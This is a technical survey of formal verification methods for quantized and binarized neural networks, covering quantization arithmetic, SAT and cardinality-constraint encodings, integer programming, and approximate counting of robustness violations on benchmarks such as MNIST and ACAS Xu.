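# Formal verification of quantized and binarized neural networks

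## Quantized networks, binarized networks and what a verifier proves

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only some of those inputs. Most verification tools analyze an idealized network that computes with real numbers, but networks on phones, cameras and cars often store numbers in eight bits or fewer and round at every layer. Since 2018, researchers have published a fairly small number of papers that try to prove properties of these low-precision networks in the arithmetic they actually use.

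A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of a layer's neurons are called its activations. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output.

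### Why engineers use few bits

Engineers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a range from about 10^-38 to 10^38, but a trained network can run with far fewer bits. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that going from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Lower precision is nearly unavoidable on the smallest devices. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes chips with a few hundred kilobytes of memory and power limits in the milliwatts, and reports that an 8-bit integer multiplication uses about a twentieth of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point one.

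Low-precision networks are also used where mistakes are dangerous. Tesla designed its Full Self-Driving chip mainly to run 8-bit networks, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *QVIP*, a paper on a verifier for multi-bit networks.

### From real numbers to integers

To quantize a network is to replace its real values by integers from a small range, together with a rule for reading the integers back. In the usual scheme the rule has two parameters besides the number of bits *b*. The scale *s* is the distance between neighbouring representable values, and the zero point *z* is the integer that stands for real zero. A real number *x* becomes

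$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\lfloor x/s \rceil + z,\; 0,\; 2^b-1\right)$$

where ⌊·⌉ rounds to the nearest integer and the clamp cuts the result off at the ends of the range. Reading it back gives *s*(*x*_int − *z*). Suppose the values in a layer run from −1 to 3 and *b* is 8. Then *s* is 4/255, about 0.0157, and *z* is 64, so −1 becomes 0, 0 becomes 64 and 3 becomes 255. Real zero has to survive without error because networks pad images with zeros and the ReLU produces zeros constantly.

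Rounding changes a value by at most half a step. Clamping can change it much more, because any value outside the range is replaced by the nearest endpoint. A larger scale reduces clamping but makes rounding coarser, and much of the skill in quantization is in balancing these two errors.

Verification papers mostly use a simpler version, in which the zero point is 0 and the scale is a power of two, 2^-F. The integer is then a fixed-point number with *F* fractional bits, and hardware can rescale it by shifting bits. Zhang and colleagues' example is a signed four-bit format with two fractional bits. Multiplying 1.2345 by 4 gives 4.938, which rounds to 5, and 5 represents 1.25. The format covers only −2 to 1.75, so 3 would become 1.75.

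*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a quantized arithmetic by its list of representable numbers, a rounding mode for results that fall between two of them, and an overflow mode for results outside their range. An exact definition needs all three because two chips with the same number of bits can differ in either mode, for example in how they round a value exactly halfway between two integers.

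Engineers can quantize a network after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network, with little or no extra data. Nagel and colleagues consider it sufficient in most cases at 8 bits. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) found that it works for large models but considerably reduces the accuracy of small ones. One cause is that the weights of different channels in a layer can differ in range by a factor of more than 100 while sharing one scale. The paper proposed simulating the rounding during training, which is called quantization-aware training and matters most below 8 bits. The stored weights stay in floating point so that training can adjust them by small amounts, but every forward pass uses rounded copies. A verifier can treat both kinds of network alike because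 it receives fixed integers and fixed arithmetic in both cases.

### One quantized layer, and one neuron in numbers

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with hats for integers, neuron *j* of a quantized layer computes

$$\hat{y}_j = \text{clamp}\left(\left\lfloor 2^{F_{\text{out}}-F_{\text{in}}-F_w} \sum_k \hat{W}_{j,k}\,\hat{x}_k + 2^{F_{\text{out}}-F_b}\,\hat{b}_j \right\rceil,\; \text{lo},\; \text{hi}\right)$$

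Here *F*_in, *F*_w, *F*_b and *F*_out are the numbers of fractional bits in the layer's inputs, weights, biases and outputs. The sum is computed in integers. Each product of a weight and an input has *F*_w + *F*_in fractional bits, and the power of two in front converts the total to the output format. The layer then rounds and clamps the result. In hidden layers the lower limit is 0, so the clamp also applies the ReLU.

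A neuron with inputs 0.616 and 0.114, weights 0.8 and −0.35, and bias 0.1 outputs 0.4928 − 0.0399 + 0.1 = 0.5529 over the real numbers. If every value instead uses six bits, four of them fractional, the step is 1/16. The inputs become 10 and 2, the weights 13 and −6, and the bias 2. The weighted sum is 13 × 10 − 6 × 2 = 118. Dividing by 16 to rescale gives 7.375, and adding the bias gives 9.375, which rounds to 9. This is within the unsigned range of 0 to 63 and represents 0.5625, about 0.01 above the real-valued output. If the bias were −0.7, its integer value would be −11 and the sum would be −3.625, which rounds to −4 and is then clamped to 0.

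Zhang and colleagues work through a whole network of this size. Its real outputs are about 0.499 and 0.640, and its quantized outputs are 8 and 10, which represent 0.5 and 0.625. Both versions predict the same class, but when two outputs are closer together, quantization errors like these can invalidate a proof that holds over the real numbers.

In the quantization scheme of Jacob and colleagues, which Google's TensorFlow Lite adopted, the scales need not be powers of two. The chip sums products of 8-bit integers in a 32-bit accumulator, multiplies the total by a precomputed constant that represents the ratio of the scales, shifts the result with rounding, and clamps it to the range from 0 to 255. A proof about the power-of-two formula therefore does not automatically apply to a network that runs under this scheme.

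### Binarized networks

Quantization reaches its limit at one bit per value. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, trained networks whose weights and hidden activations are all +1 or −1. The product of two such values is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a neuron's weighted sum is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. A processor can compute this sum with a bitwise comparison and a count of ones, without multiplication.

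The sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train a binarized network directly. Courbariaux and his co-authors kept a real-valued weight behind each binary one. In the backward pass, they passed the gradient through the sign function unchanged, but only where the function's real-valued input lay between −1 and 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their better network had an error rate of 0.96%, against 0.94% for an ordinary network. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where the error rate was 10.15%, against 7.62% for the best full-precision network in their comparison. Jacob and colleagues wrote that one-bit networks often lose substantial accuracy.

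For verification the useful description is the one that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) give in *BDD4BNN*, a paper on counting violations in binarized networks. The network is a chain of blocks. Each internal block takes a vector **x** of +1s and −1s and has three layers:

- a linear layer, which computes *y* = ⟨**x**, **w**⟩ + *b* for each neuron, with binary weights **w** and a real bias *b*;
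- a batch normalization layer, which computes α(*y* − μ)/σ + γ with four real constants per neuron that training has fixed;
- a sign layer, which gives +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise.

The final block has a linear layer and an argmax, which returns the position of the largest output, or the first such position in case of a tie.

Suppose a neuron has inputs (+1, −1, +1), weights (+1, +1, −1) and bias 0.5. One input agrees with its weight and two disagree, so the linear layer gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. With μ = −1, σ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, batch normalization turns this into 0.35, and the neuron outputs +1. Without the normalization, it would output −1. The block's real constants only determine how many inputs must agree with their weights for the neuron to output +1, which is why a binarized neuron translates so readily into logic.

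The first layer of many binarized networks is an exception because its inputs are 8-bit image pixels. Courbariaux and his co-authors fed these pixels in directly. For BDD4BNN, Zhang and her co-authors shrank the images and binarized the pixels, so the entire network maps bits to a class.

### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, and a condition that its outputs must satisfy whenever the input condition holds. Tools normally search for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but whose output violates the second. The proof consists of showing that no counterexample exists.

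Nearly all of this literature concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *u*, such as a picture of a 7, if it gives every input in a chosen region around *u* the same class. For multi-bit networks the region is usually a box, in which each coordinate may differ from that of *u* by at most *r*. The inputs of a quantized network are integers, so the box is finite, but it can be too large to check one input at a time. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can change by at most one step up or down, the image has up to 3^784 variants, or about 10^374.

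With binary inputs, the natural region is a Hamming ball, the set of inputs that differ from *u* in at most *r* positions. For an image of 100 binary pixels and *r* = 4, the ball contains 4,087,976 inputs. A program could check them all, but increasing *r* to 5 adds about 75 million more.

In the QVIP paper, Zhang and colleagues compare the classes in the region with the class that the network gives to *u* itself, whereas the BDD4BNN paper uses the true class of *u*. Under the first definition, a network can be robust at *u* even if it misclassifies *u*. Both definitions are local, so a proof of robustness for one picture of a 7 does not prove robustness for another.

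A verifier can also count how many inputs in the region violate the property. Zhang and colleagues argue in the BDD4BNN paper that violations almost surely exist in any region of interest, so a yes-or-no answer has little value, while a proportion such as 1 in 10,000 could support a probabilistic guarantee. Counting can also separate errors by kind, which is useful because mistaking a dog for a cat may be tolerable where mistaking a tree for a car is not. The argument is good for random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided that every input in the region is about equally likely. It is weaker against an attacker, who needs only one violation and may be able to find it however rare it is. The methods for counting violations differ a good deal from those for checking whether any exist.

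A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. The scoring rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of how the field weighs the two. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got nothing if it ran out of time. When tools disagreed, the tool claiming a violation had to produce the input that caused it, and the organizers ran the network on that input.

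A verifier is sound or complete only with respect to a particular model of the network, so a tool that is sound for the real-valued network can still be wrong about the quantized one. Completeness also doesn't help much if the verifier runs out of time, which is how complete methods usually fail.

### The solvers

Few authors write a search procedure from scratch. They translate the network and the negated property into a form that an existing solver accepts.

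A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either returns an assignment that makes it true or reports that none exists. When the formula describes a violation, a satisfying assignment is a counterexample, and a report that none exists proves that the violation cannot occur. The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, although good solvers often do far better. A model counter takes the same kind of formula and returns the exact or approximate number of satisfying assignments.

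An SMT solver accepts richer formulas than a SAT solver, with variables that may be real numbers, integers or fixed-width machine words. Typically, a SAT engine handles the formula's Boolean structure while a specialized procedure checks whether the arithmetic is consistent. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built such a procedure, *Reluplex*, for real arithmetic with ReLUs. Bit-vector logic, which represents a 6-bit integer as six bits, is more relevant to quantized networks.

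An integer linear programming solver takes linear equations and inequalities over integer variables, often with a quantity to maximize, and returns a best solution or a proof that none exists. Rounding and clamping are nonlinear step functions, so an encoding needs extra 0-or-1 variables to record which step a neuron is on.

A binary decision diagram is a graph that represents a true-or-false function. To evaluate the function, one checks the variable at each node and follows one of two edges depending on its value, until reaching a leaf marked 0 or 1. Building the graph requires the function and an order for its variables. Counting the inputs that make the function true then takes time proportional to the graph's size. However, the graph can be enormous, and finding the best order is a hard problem.

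Bound propagation takes a set of inputs and computes a set guaranteed to contain every corresponding output. For the neuron computed above, suppose the first integer input ranges from 9 to 11 and the second from 1 to 3. The integer product then lies between 13 × 9 − 6 × 3 = 99 and 13 × 11 − 6 × 1 = 137, and the output between 8 and 11. If every output in the final set satisfies the property, the property is proved. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the set may contain values that the network never produces. Plain intervals, for instance, ignore that neurons in one layer share their inputs, and the bounds loosen from layer to layer. The method is therefore sound but incomplete on its own. Tools address this by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one separately. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, does this on graphics processors.

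### Test cases and research groups

Two test cases, MNIST and ACAS Xu, recur in this research. MNIST consists of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The networks came from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and they advise the aircraft whether to turn. Both test cases are tiny by modern machine-learning standards, but Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) still used ACAS Xu to compare methods in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*.

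A few groups have done much of the work. Fu Song and Yedi Zhang developed BDD4BNN and QVIP at ShanghaiTech University with collaborators including Jun Sun of Singapore Management University. Song later moved to the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang to the National University of Singapore. At IST Austria, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić worked on bit-vector solving and the theoretical difficulty of the problem. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and others developed Reluplex at Stanford, and its successor, Marabou, has been extended to binarized networks. Haoze Wu, who worked on that extension, was at Amherst College and VMware Research by late 2025. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard at MIT studied exact verification of binarized networks and how floating-point rounding can undermine proofs. Kuldeep Meel, a specialist in model counting, and his collaborators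 contributed much to the counting of violations. At the University of Manchester, Edoardo Manino and colleagues use software verification to analyse the code that implements a network.

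## Binarized networks as logic and integer problems (2018 to 2026)

A binarized neuron outputs +1 when enough of its inputs agree with its weights or, for some neurons, when few enough do. These conditions are cardinality constraints, which SAT researchers had studied for years before anyone trained a binarized network. Verifiers for binarized networks differ mainly in how they handle these constraints. Some convert them to clauses for a standard SAT solver, others convert them to linear inequalities for an integer programming solver, and one solver works on them directly.

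### From a neuron to a cardinality constraint

Take a neuron with *n* inputs, each +1 or −1, binary weights **w** and bias *b*. With batch normalization, it outputs +1 if

$$\frac{\alpha\,(\langle \mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}\rangle + b - \mu)}{\sigma} + \gamma \ge 0$$

The constant σ is always positive. If α is positive too, subtracting γ, multiplying by σ/α and moving the remaining constants to the right gives

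$$\langle \mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}\rangle \ge t, \qquad t = \mu - b - \frac{\sigma\gamma}{\alpha}$$

If *A* inputs agree with their weights, *n* − *A* disagree, so the sum on the left is 2*A* − *n*. The neuron therefore outputs +1 when *A* ≥ (*n* + *t*)/2. Because *A* is a whole number, this is the same as *A* ≥ *k*, where *k* is (*n* + *t*)/2 rounded up.

The logical encoding treats +1 as true and −1 as false. An input with weight +1 agrees with its weight when the literal *x*_j is true, and an input with weight −1 agrees when the literal ¬*x*_j is true. The neuron outputs +1 if at least *k* of these *n* literals are true.

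If a neuron has four inputs, weights (+1, −1, +1, +1) and *t* = 0.6, then (4 + 0.6)/2 = 2.3, which rounds up to *k* = 3. The neuron therefore outputs +1 if at least three of *x*₁, ¬*x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ are true. Two agreements would give a sum of 0, which is below 0.6, while three give a sum of 2. For the earlier three-input neuron, *t* is −1.7 and *k* is 1, so one agreement was enough.

In the four-input example, the sum can only be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, so any *t* above 0 and up to 2 gives the same *k* and the same neuron. A verifier therefore doesn't need real-number arithmetic, and its answer is exact for any device that applies the same thresholds.

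A negative α reverses the inequality. The neuron then outputs +1 when the sum is at most *t*, so the number of true literals may be at most (*n* + *t*)/2, rounded down. With the same weights and *t*, the example neuron would output +1 if at most two of the four literals were true, or equivalently if at least two of ¬*x*₁, *x*₂, ¬*x*₃ and ¬*x*₄ were true. If α is 0, the output is constant and depends only on the sign of γ. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed to be the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network. For negative α, they mention the change in rounding but do not write out the reversed inequality. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, write it out, which makes their version the better one to implement.

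The output layer can also be encoded with cardinality constraints. Class *i* scores at least as high as class *j* if ⟨**x**, **a**_i − **a**_j⟩ ≥ *b*_j − *b*_i, where **a**_i and **a**_j are the weights of the two classes. Inputs to which both classes give the same weight cancel out, which leaves a cardinality constraint over the remaining inputs.

To check local robustness, a verifier combines the constraints for all neurons with constraints that define the input region and require another class to score higher than the correct one. The encoding also works for other properties. For example, a verifier can check whether two networks always agree by encoding both with the same inputs and requiring different outputs. BDD4BNN builds its decision diagrams from the same cardinality constraints.

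### Translation into clauses

Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, each of which requires at least one of several literals to be true. The example constraint needs six clauses, one for each pair of literals, because at least three of the four literals are true exactly when every pair contains a true literal. This approach is impractical for larger neurons, since one with 100 inputs and *k* = 50 would need about 10^29 clauses.

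Narodytska and her co-authors instead used the sequential counter, which Carsten Sinz had published in 2005. It adds auxiliary variables that keep a running count. The variable *r*_{i,j} is true if at least *j* of the first *i* literals are true, so

$$r_{i,j} \Leftrightarrow r_{i-1,j} \lor (l_i \land r_{i-1,j-1})$$

The first *i* literals include *j* true ones if the first *i* − 1 already do, or if the first *i* − 1 include *j* − 1 true ones and literal *i* is true. When all four inputs in the example are +1, the literals are true, false, true and true. The running count is 1, 1, 2, 3, so *r*_{4,3} is true and the neuron outputs +1.

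A counter needs up to *n* × *k* auxiliary variables, and each of the rules that define them becomes about four clauses. A neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 can require 20,000 variables and 80,000 clauses. A layer of 100 such neurons can require 2 million variables and 8 million clauses, so even small networks produce very large formulas. Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons and three of 100. Their formulas had 5 million clauses on average, and the largest had about 12 million.

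They trained this network on MNIST, where it was 95.7% accurate, and on two harder variants of MNIST. Two extra layers binarized the grey-scale pixels. For each data set they took 200 correctly classified images, let every pixel change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels, and gave the solver five minutes per image. On ordinary MNIST with changes of up to one grey level, the SAT solver settled 180 of the 200 cases, while an integer programming solver using an equivalent encoding settled 130.

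Robustness was harder to prove on the variant that has patches of other images as backgrounds. The SAT solver proved the network robust on 138 images for one grey level, 20 for three and 3 for five. Much of this decline occurred because the network was not robust on many images, for which the solver found misclassified inputs. But the solver also ran out of time on almost half the images at both three and five grey levels.

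The paper also evaluated a search that splits the network in two. In the first query, a SAT solver finds an allowed input and the outputs it produces in the network's first block. In the second, it checks whether these outputs lead to a wrong class. If they do not, the solver extracts a subset of them that rules out an error, forbids that combination, and returns to the first query. The loop ends when the solver finds a counterexample or has excluded every output of the first block. This usually took less time than solving the whole formula at once, but on ordinary MNIST it settled slightly fewer cases.

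### Shared sums and sparse networks

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, made the formulas smaller by sharing work between neurons. They treated the network as a digital circuit in which each neuron counts the inputs that match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. If several neurons in a layer have the same weights on some of their inputs, the circuit can count the matches on those inputs once for all of them. When *p* neurons have the same weights on *q* inputs, this saves (*p* − 1) × *q* counting steps.

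Finding the best way to share is NP-hard. The paper proves that even a polynomial-time scheme for approximating the best solution arbitrarily closely is very unlikely to exist, so its tool uses a greedy search. The verification problem as a whole is NP-complete.

The tests checked whether any input could give high scores to two classes at once, such as a stop sign and a priority road sign. On a traffic-sign network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the plain encoding ran out of memory on a machine with 250 GB, while the factored one took just under ten minutes. Factoring also at least halved the solving time on most smaller problems. But for every query on the largest network, the solver found an input with the unwanted behaviour, which is often much easier than proving that none exists. It proved that no such input exists only for networks with 300 and 1,500 hidden neurons. On the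 1,500-neuron network, factoring increased the time from 31 to 41 minutes.

Another option is to train a network that produces smaller formulas. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, changed both the architecture and the training procedure, and reported large speedups on all the data sets they tested without a loss of accuracy. One technique was ternary quantization, which sets small weights to 0 and the others to +1 or −1. An input with weight 0 drops out of the neuron's constraint. According to Jia and Rinard, the MNIST network from this work had about 20,000 non-zero weights and was 95.2% accurate. With 784 inputs and hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, it would have had about 620,000 weights if none had been zero. Jia and Rinard still considered the existing verifiers too slow to measure robustness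 meaningfully, and noted that the evaluation covered only fully connected networks.

### A solver that counts directly

Jia and Rinard changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, extends the SAT solver MiniSat to store a neuron's cardinality constraint as a single object instead of thousands of clauses.

A modern SAT solver repeats three steps. It picks an undecided variable and gives it a value. It then propagates the consequences by finding clauses in which every literal except one is false and making the remaining literal true. If this makes some clause false, the solver traces the conflict back to the choices that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and continues from an earlier point.

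MiniSatCS keeps all three steps but adds two propagation rules for cardinality constraints. For each constraint, it counts the literals known to be true and those known to be false, and updates the counts whenever a variable changes. One rule infers the neuron's output from its inputs, and the other infers inputs from the output. In the four-input example, an output of +1 needs three true literals. If the solver sets *x*₁ to −1, one literal is false and the output is still undetermined. If it then sets *x*₂ to +1, a second literal is false, so at most two can be true and the output must be −1, whatever *x*₃ and *x*₄ are. If the output is already known to be +1 when *x*₁ becomes −1, the other three literals must all be true, so the solver immediately sets *x*₂ to −1 and *x*₃ and *x*₄ to +1.

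In comparisons on the same networks, MiniSatCS was always the fastest solver. By mean solving time, it was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times faster than ordinary MiniSat, the SMT solver Z3 and RoundingSat (a solver for linear constraints over true-or-false variables), with an average speedup of 40. Users still have to trust the solver's code when it reports that no counterexample exists, so successors such as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) add proofs that a separate program can check.

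### Training for the solver

Even this solver was too slow for large networks trained in the ordinary way. On an MNIST network with four convolutional layers, it failed to finish within an hour on 70% of the test images, even though the weights were already sparse. Most of the progress came from changing how the networks were trained.

Jia and Rinard found that ternary quantization set 81% of all weights in a small convolutional network to zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each non-zero weight there appears in many constraints. Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number that only determines whether the weight is kept or set to zero, so training can remove a weight without first shrinking it. This spread the zeros much more evenly across the layers, raising the share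 of zero weights to 91% in the first layer but only to 84% overall. On MNIST, the mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%.

For larger networks they also had to reduce the thresholds. They wrote each constraint as "at most *b* literals are true" and added a training penalty for *b* above 5. When *b* is small, the solver can determine a neuron's output after only a few literals are set to true. A small *b* also makes the output more predictable, since the output on random inputs is most uncertain when *b* is about half the number of literals.

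On the larger MNIST network, the penalty reduced the average *b* from 148 to 2.7. The mean solving time fell from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds, and many of the runs without the penalty were stopped after an hour. Accuracy fell more this time, from 98.9% to 96.3% on MNIST and from 53.9% to 35.2% on CIFAR-10. However, the CIFAR-10 network became more robust, and its accuracy under a standard attack rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

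The remaining problem was to train networks robust enough for a verifier to prove their robustness. The usual approach is adversarial training, in which an attack searches for a harmful change to each training image and the network learns from the changed image. The attack follows gradients, and it missed many errors when the gradient of the sign function was cut off abruptly at −1 and 1, as in Courbariaux et al. One CIFAR-10 network kept 22.8% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could prove both correct classification and robustness for only 11.1% of the test images.

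Jia and Rinard replaced the hard cutoff with a smooth curve, multiplying the gradient by 1 − tanh²(α*r*), where *r* is the input to the sign function. They used a single α for the whole network, unrelated to the constant in batch normalization, and chose it to maximize the attack's success. This raised the proved share to 20.1%. Also training on counterexamples that the verifier had found and the attack had missed raised it to 22.6%.

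### Speed and accuracy against real-valued networks

The main comparison was with results published by Kai Xiao and colleagues, who used an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming on real-valued networks of the same architectures. The larger architecture has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 48,000 neurons on MNIST, but each neuron depends on only a few inputs because the mask removes most of the weights. In the table below, the bound is the largest change allowed to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Times include building and solving the formula.

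| Data set and bound | Time per image, binarized | Time per image, real-valued | Verified accuracy, binarized | Verified accuracy, real-valued | Ordinary accuracy, binarized | Ordinary accuracy, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 s | 157 s | 91.7% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 s | 204 s | 77.6% | 59.6% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 s | 366 s | 30.5% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 61.4% |
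| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 s | 422 s | 22.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |

Across both architectures, Jia and Rinard reported that the binarized networks took 338 to 2,441 times less total time to verify than the real-valued networks. They took the real-valued times from the earlier paper, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of hundreds. No binarized run in the comparison reached the 120-second time limit.

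The paper describes verified accuracy as comparable in most cases, which is generous. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller bound, the real-valued networks led their binarized counterparts by 11 percentage points for the large architecture and 20 for the small one. The binarized network's lead on MNIST at a bound of 0.3 is also misleading, because the real-valued verifier ran out of time on 24% of the images. For the small real-valued network, the same verifier proved 80.7% of the images robust, more than were proved for either binarized network.

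Rounding the inputs also made the problem easier. The binarized networks first rounded each pixel to a multiple of a step slightly larger than twice the largest bound. For MNIST the step was 0.61, so even with a bound of 0.3, a pixel could take at most two rounded values, and a completely black pixel could not change. The proofs are still valid because the rounding is part of the network, but they cover far fewer distinct inputs to the first binarized layer than they would if the network used all 256 grey levels.

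Because the encoding is purely logical, it can also handle questions that are awkward to pose as continuous optimization. The paper reports verification results for a pair of MNIST networks that rejects an image unless both agree on its class. With a perturbation bound of 0.3, an attacker could make the pair accept a wrong answer for 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the better of the two networks alone. The mean solving time was 0.003 seconds.

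### Mixed networks and integer programs

Cardinality constraints require binary inputs, but many practical networks are only partly binarized. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended Marabou to networks that combine binarized and ordinary layers. Each sign function adds two cases to the search, a negative input with output −1 and a nonnegative input with output +1. They also added deduction steps that narrow the search and a way to divide a query among several processors.

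Mixed-integer programming combines binary and real variables. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) applied a simple formulation to MNIST networks and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. They compared its running time with that of verifiers for full-precision networks and suggested that faster verification might justify the extra difficulty of training a binarized network.

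In an integer program, the four-input neuron becomes two inequalities. Let *y* be 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 otherwise, and let *A* again be the number of agreements. Then

$$A \ge 3y, \qquad A \le 2 + 2y$$

If *y* is 1, the first inequality requires at least three agreements and the second has no effect. If *y* is 0, the second allows at most two agreements and the first has no effect. Inequalities that a variable can switch off in this way are called big-M constraints.

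The solver first relaxes the problem by letting every 0-or-1 variable take any value in between. This gives a linear program that is easy to solve, and its optimum bounds the true one. With big-M constraints, the bound tends to be loose. If the neuron has two agreements, *y* should be 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 2/3. The error grows from layer to layer, and the solver then has to split the problem into many cases.

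Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tightened this formulation in two ways. Their program maximizes the amount by which another class's score exceeds that of the correct class, and the input is verified if the maximum is not positive. Earlier work solved a separate integer program for each alternative class, which meant nine for MNIST. Kim and Luedtke added variables that choose the alternative class, so one program covers them all.

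Their second change was to add inequalities that every reachable output of a layer satisfies. The method works through the network layer by layer, starting from the input region. It first computes the largest and smallest sums each neuron can receive. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, it fixes the neuron's output. If the problem is still unsolved, the method looks for pairs of neurons whose outputs exclude each other. For example, to show that neurons *i* and *j* never both output 1, it maximizes the weighted sum of *i* while requiring *j* to output 1, and checks whether the maximum stays below the threshold of *i*. This auxiliary program covers only one layer and contains no big-M constraints, so it is much easier to solve than the original. The method also stores examples of outputs it has already found, which lets it discard many candidate pairs without solving a program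 for them.

Kim and Luedtke tested nine MNIST networks with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons, using ten images for each network and a limit of one hour per problem. They limited the sum of the changes to all pixels, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. On the smallest network, all the methods verified an average change of 7.23. On the largest, separate programs for each class verified an average change of 0.64. The single program reached 2.17, fixing neurons raised this to 2.34, and adding the pair inequalities raised it to 3.88.

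The pair inequalities also reduced the solver's search. Over 445 problems, fixing neurons cut the average verification time from 212 seconds with the single program alone to 41 seconds, and adding the pair inequalities cut it to 26. The average number of cases the solver explored fell from about 9,200 to 78 and then to 7. Single-neuron inequalities that Shaoning Han and Andrés Gómez had proposed in 2021 increased the average time on these problems to 259 seconds.

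Integer programming has the advantage that the same formulation works for different kinds of input region. When Kim and Luedtke limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, the best average bound they could verify on one mid-sized network was 0.032, or about 8 of 255 grey levels. Jia and Rinard verified bounds of 0.3 in a fraction of a second, but on networks they had trained to be robust and easy to verify. Kim and Luedtke used conventionally trained networks and compared their method only with other integer programs, so their results do not show whether it would beat a direct SAT solver on the same network.

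Linear programs are not the only possible relaxation. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) takes up the problem with polynomials, which fit binarized networks well. A variable is +1 or −1 exactly when its square is 1, and if *y* now stands for the ±1 output of the example neuron, the whole neuron becomes

$$y^2 = 1, \qquad y\,(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 0.6) \ge 0$$

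The inequality forces *y* to have the same sign as the expression in brackets, without a big-M constant. Polynomial optimization replaces a system like this with a convex problem whose optimum bounds the original system's optimum. Sparse versions keep the convex problem smaller because each constraint involves only some of the variables. Like bound propagation, this approach is sound but incomplete unless a search over cases follows.

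## Counting violations approximately, with proofs that can be checked (2019 to 2025)

Two years before the BDD4BNN paper, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* for counting violations instead of only looking for one. They pointed out that training is a statistical process and that designers usually claim only that a system behaves well with high probability, so the existence of a violation should not be surprising.

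Their benchmark supports this argument. In 835 of its 960 robustness questions about small digit classifiers, the region includes at least one violation, so a yes-or-no verifier would give the same answer to 87% of the questions.

### When a count helps

A low count of violations does not protect against an attacker who knows the weights, because the attacker can search for violations by following the network's gradients or by giving the formula to a solver. Every violation the solver finds is a working attack. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a faster solver for binarized networks, which settled all 960 questions within 75 seconds each.

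The yes-or-no question is therefore the right one when an attacker chooses the inputs or when a single failure is unacceptable. Counts are useful for random disturbances and for comparisons, such as whether a training method reduced the number of errors or on how many inputs a planted backdoor works.

A count can be interpreted as a probability only if all inputs in the region are equally likely. Even simple noise, such as flipping each pixel independently with a small probability, does not meet this condition. It produces a few flips far more often than many, so the count for each number of flips would need its own weight. Baluta and her co-authors mention weighted counting as an extension but did not build it.

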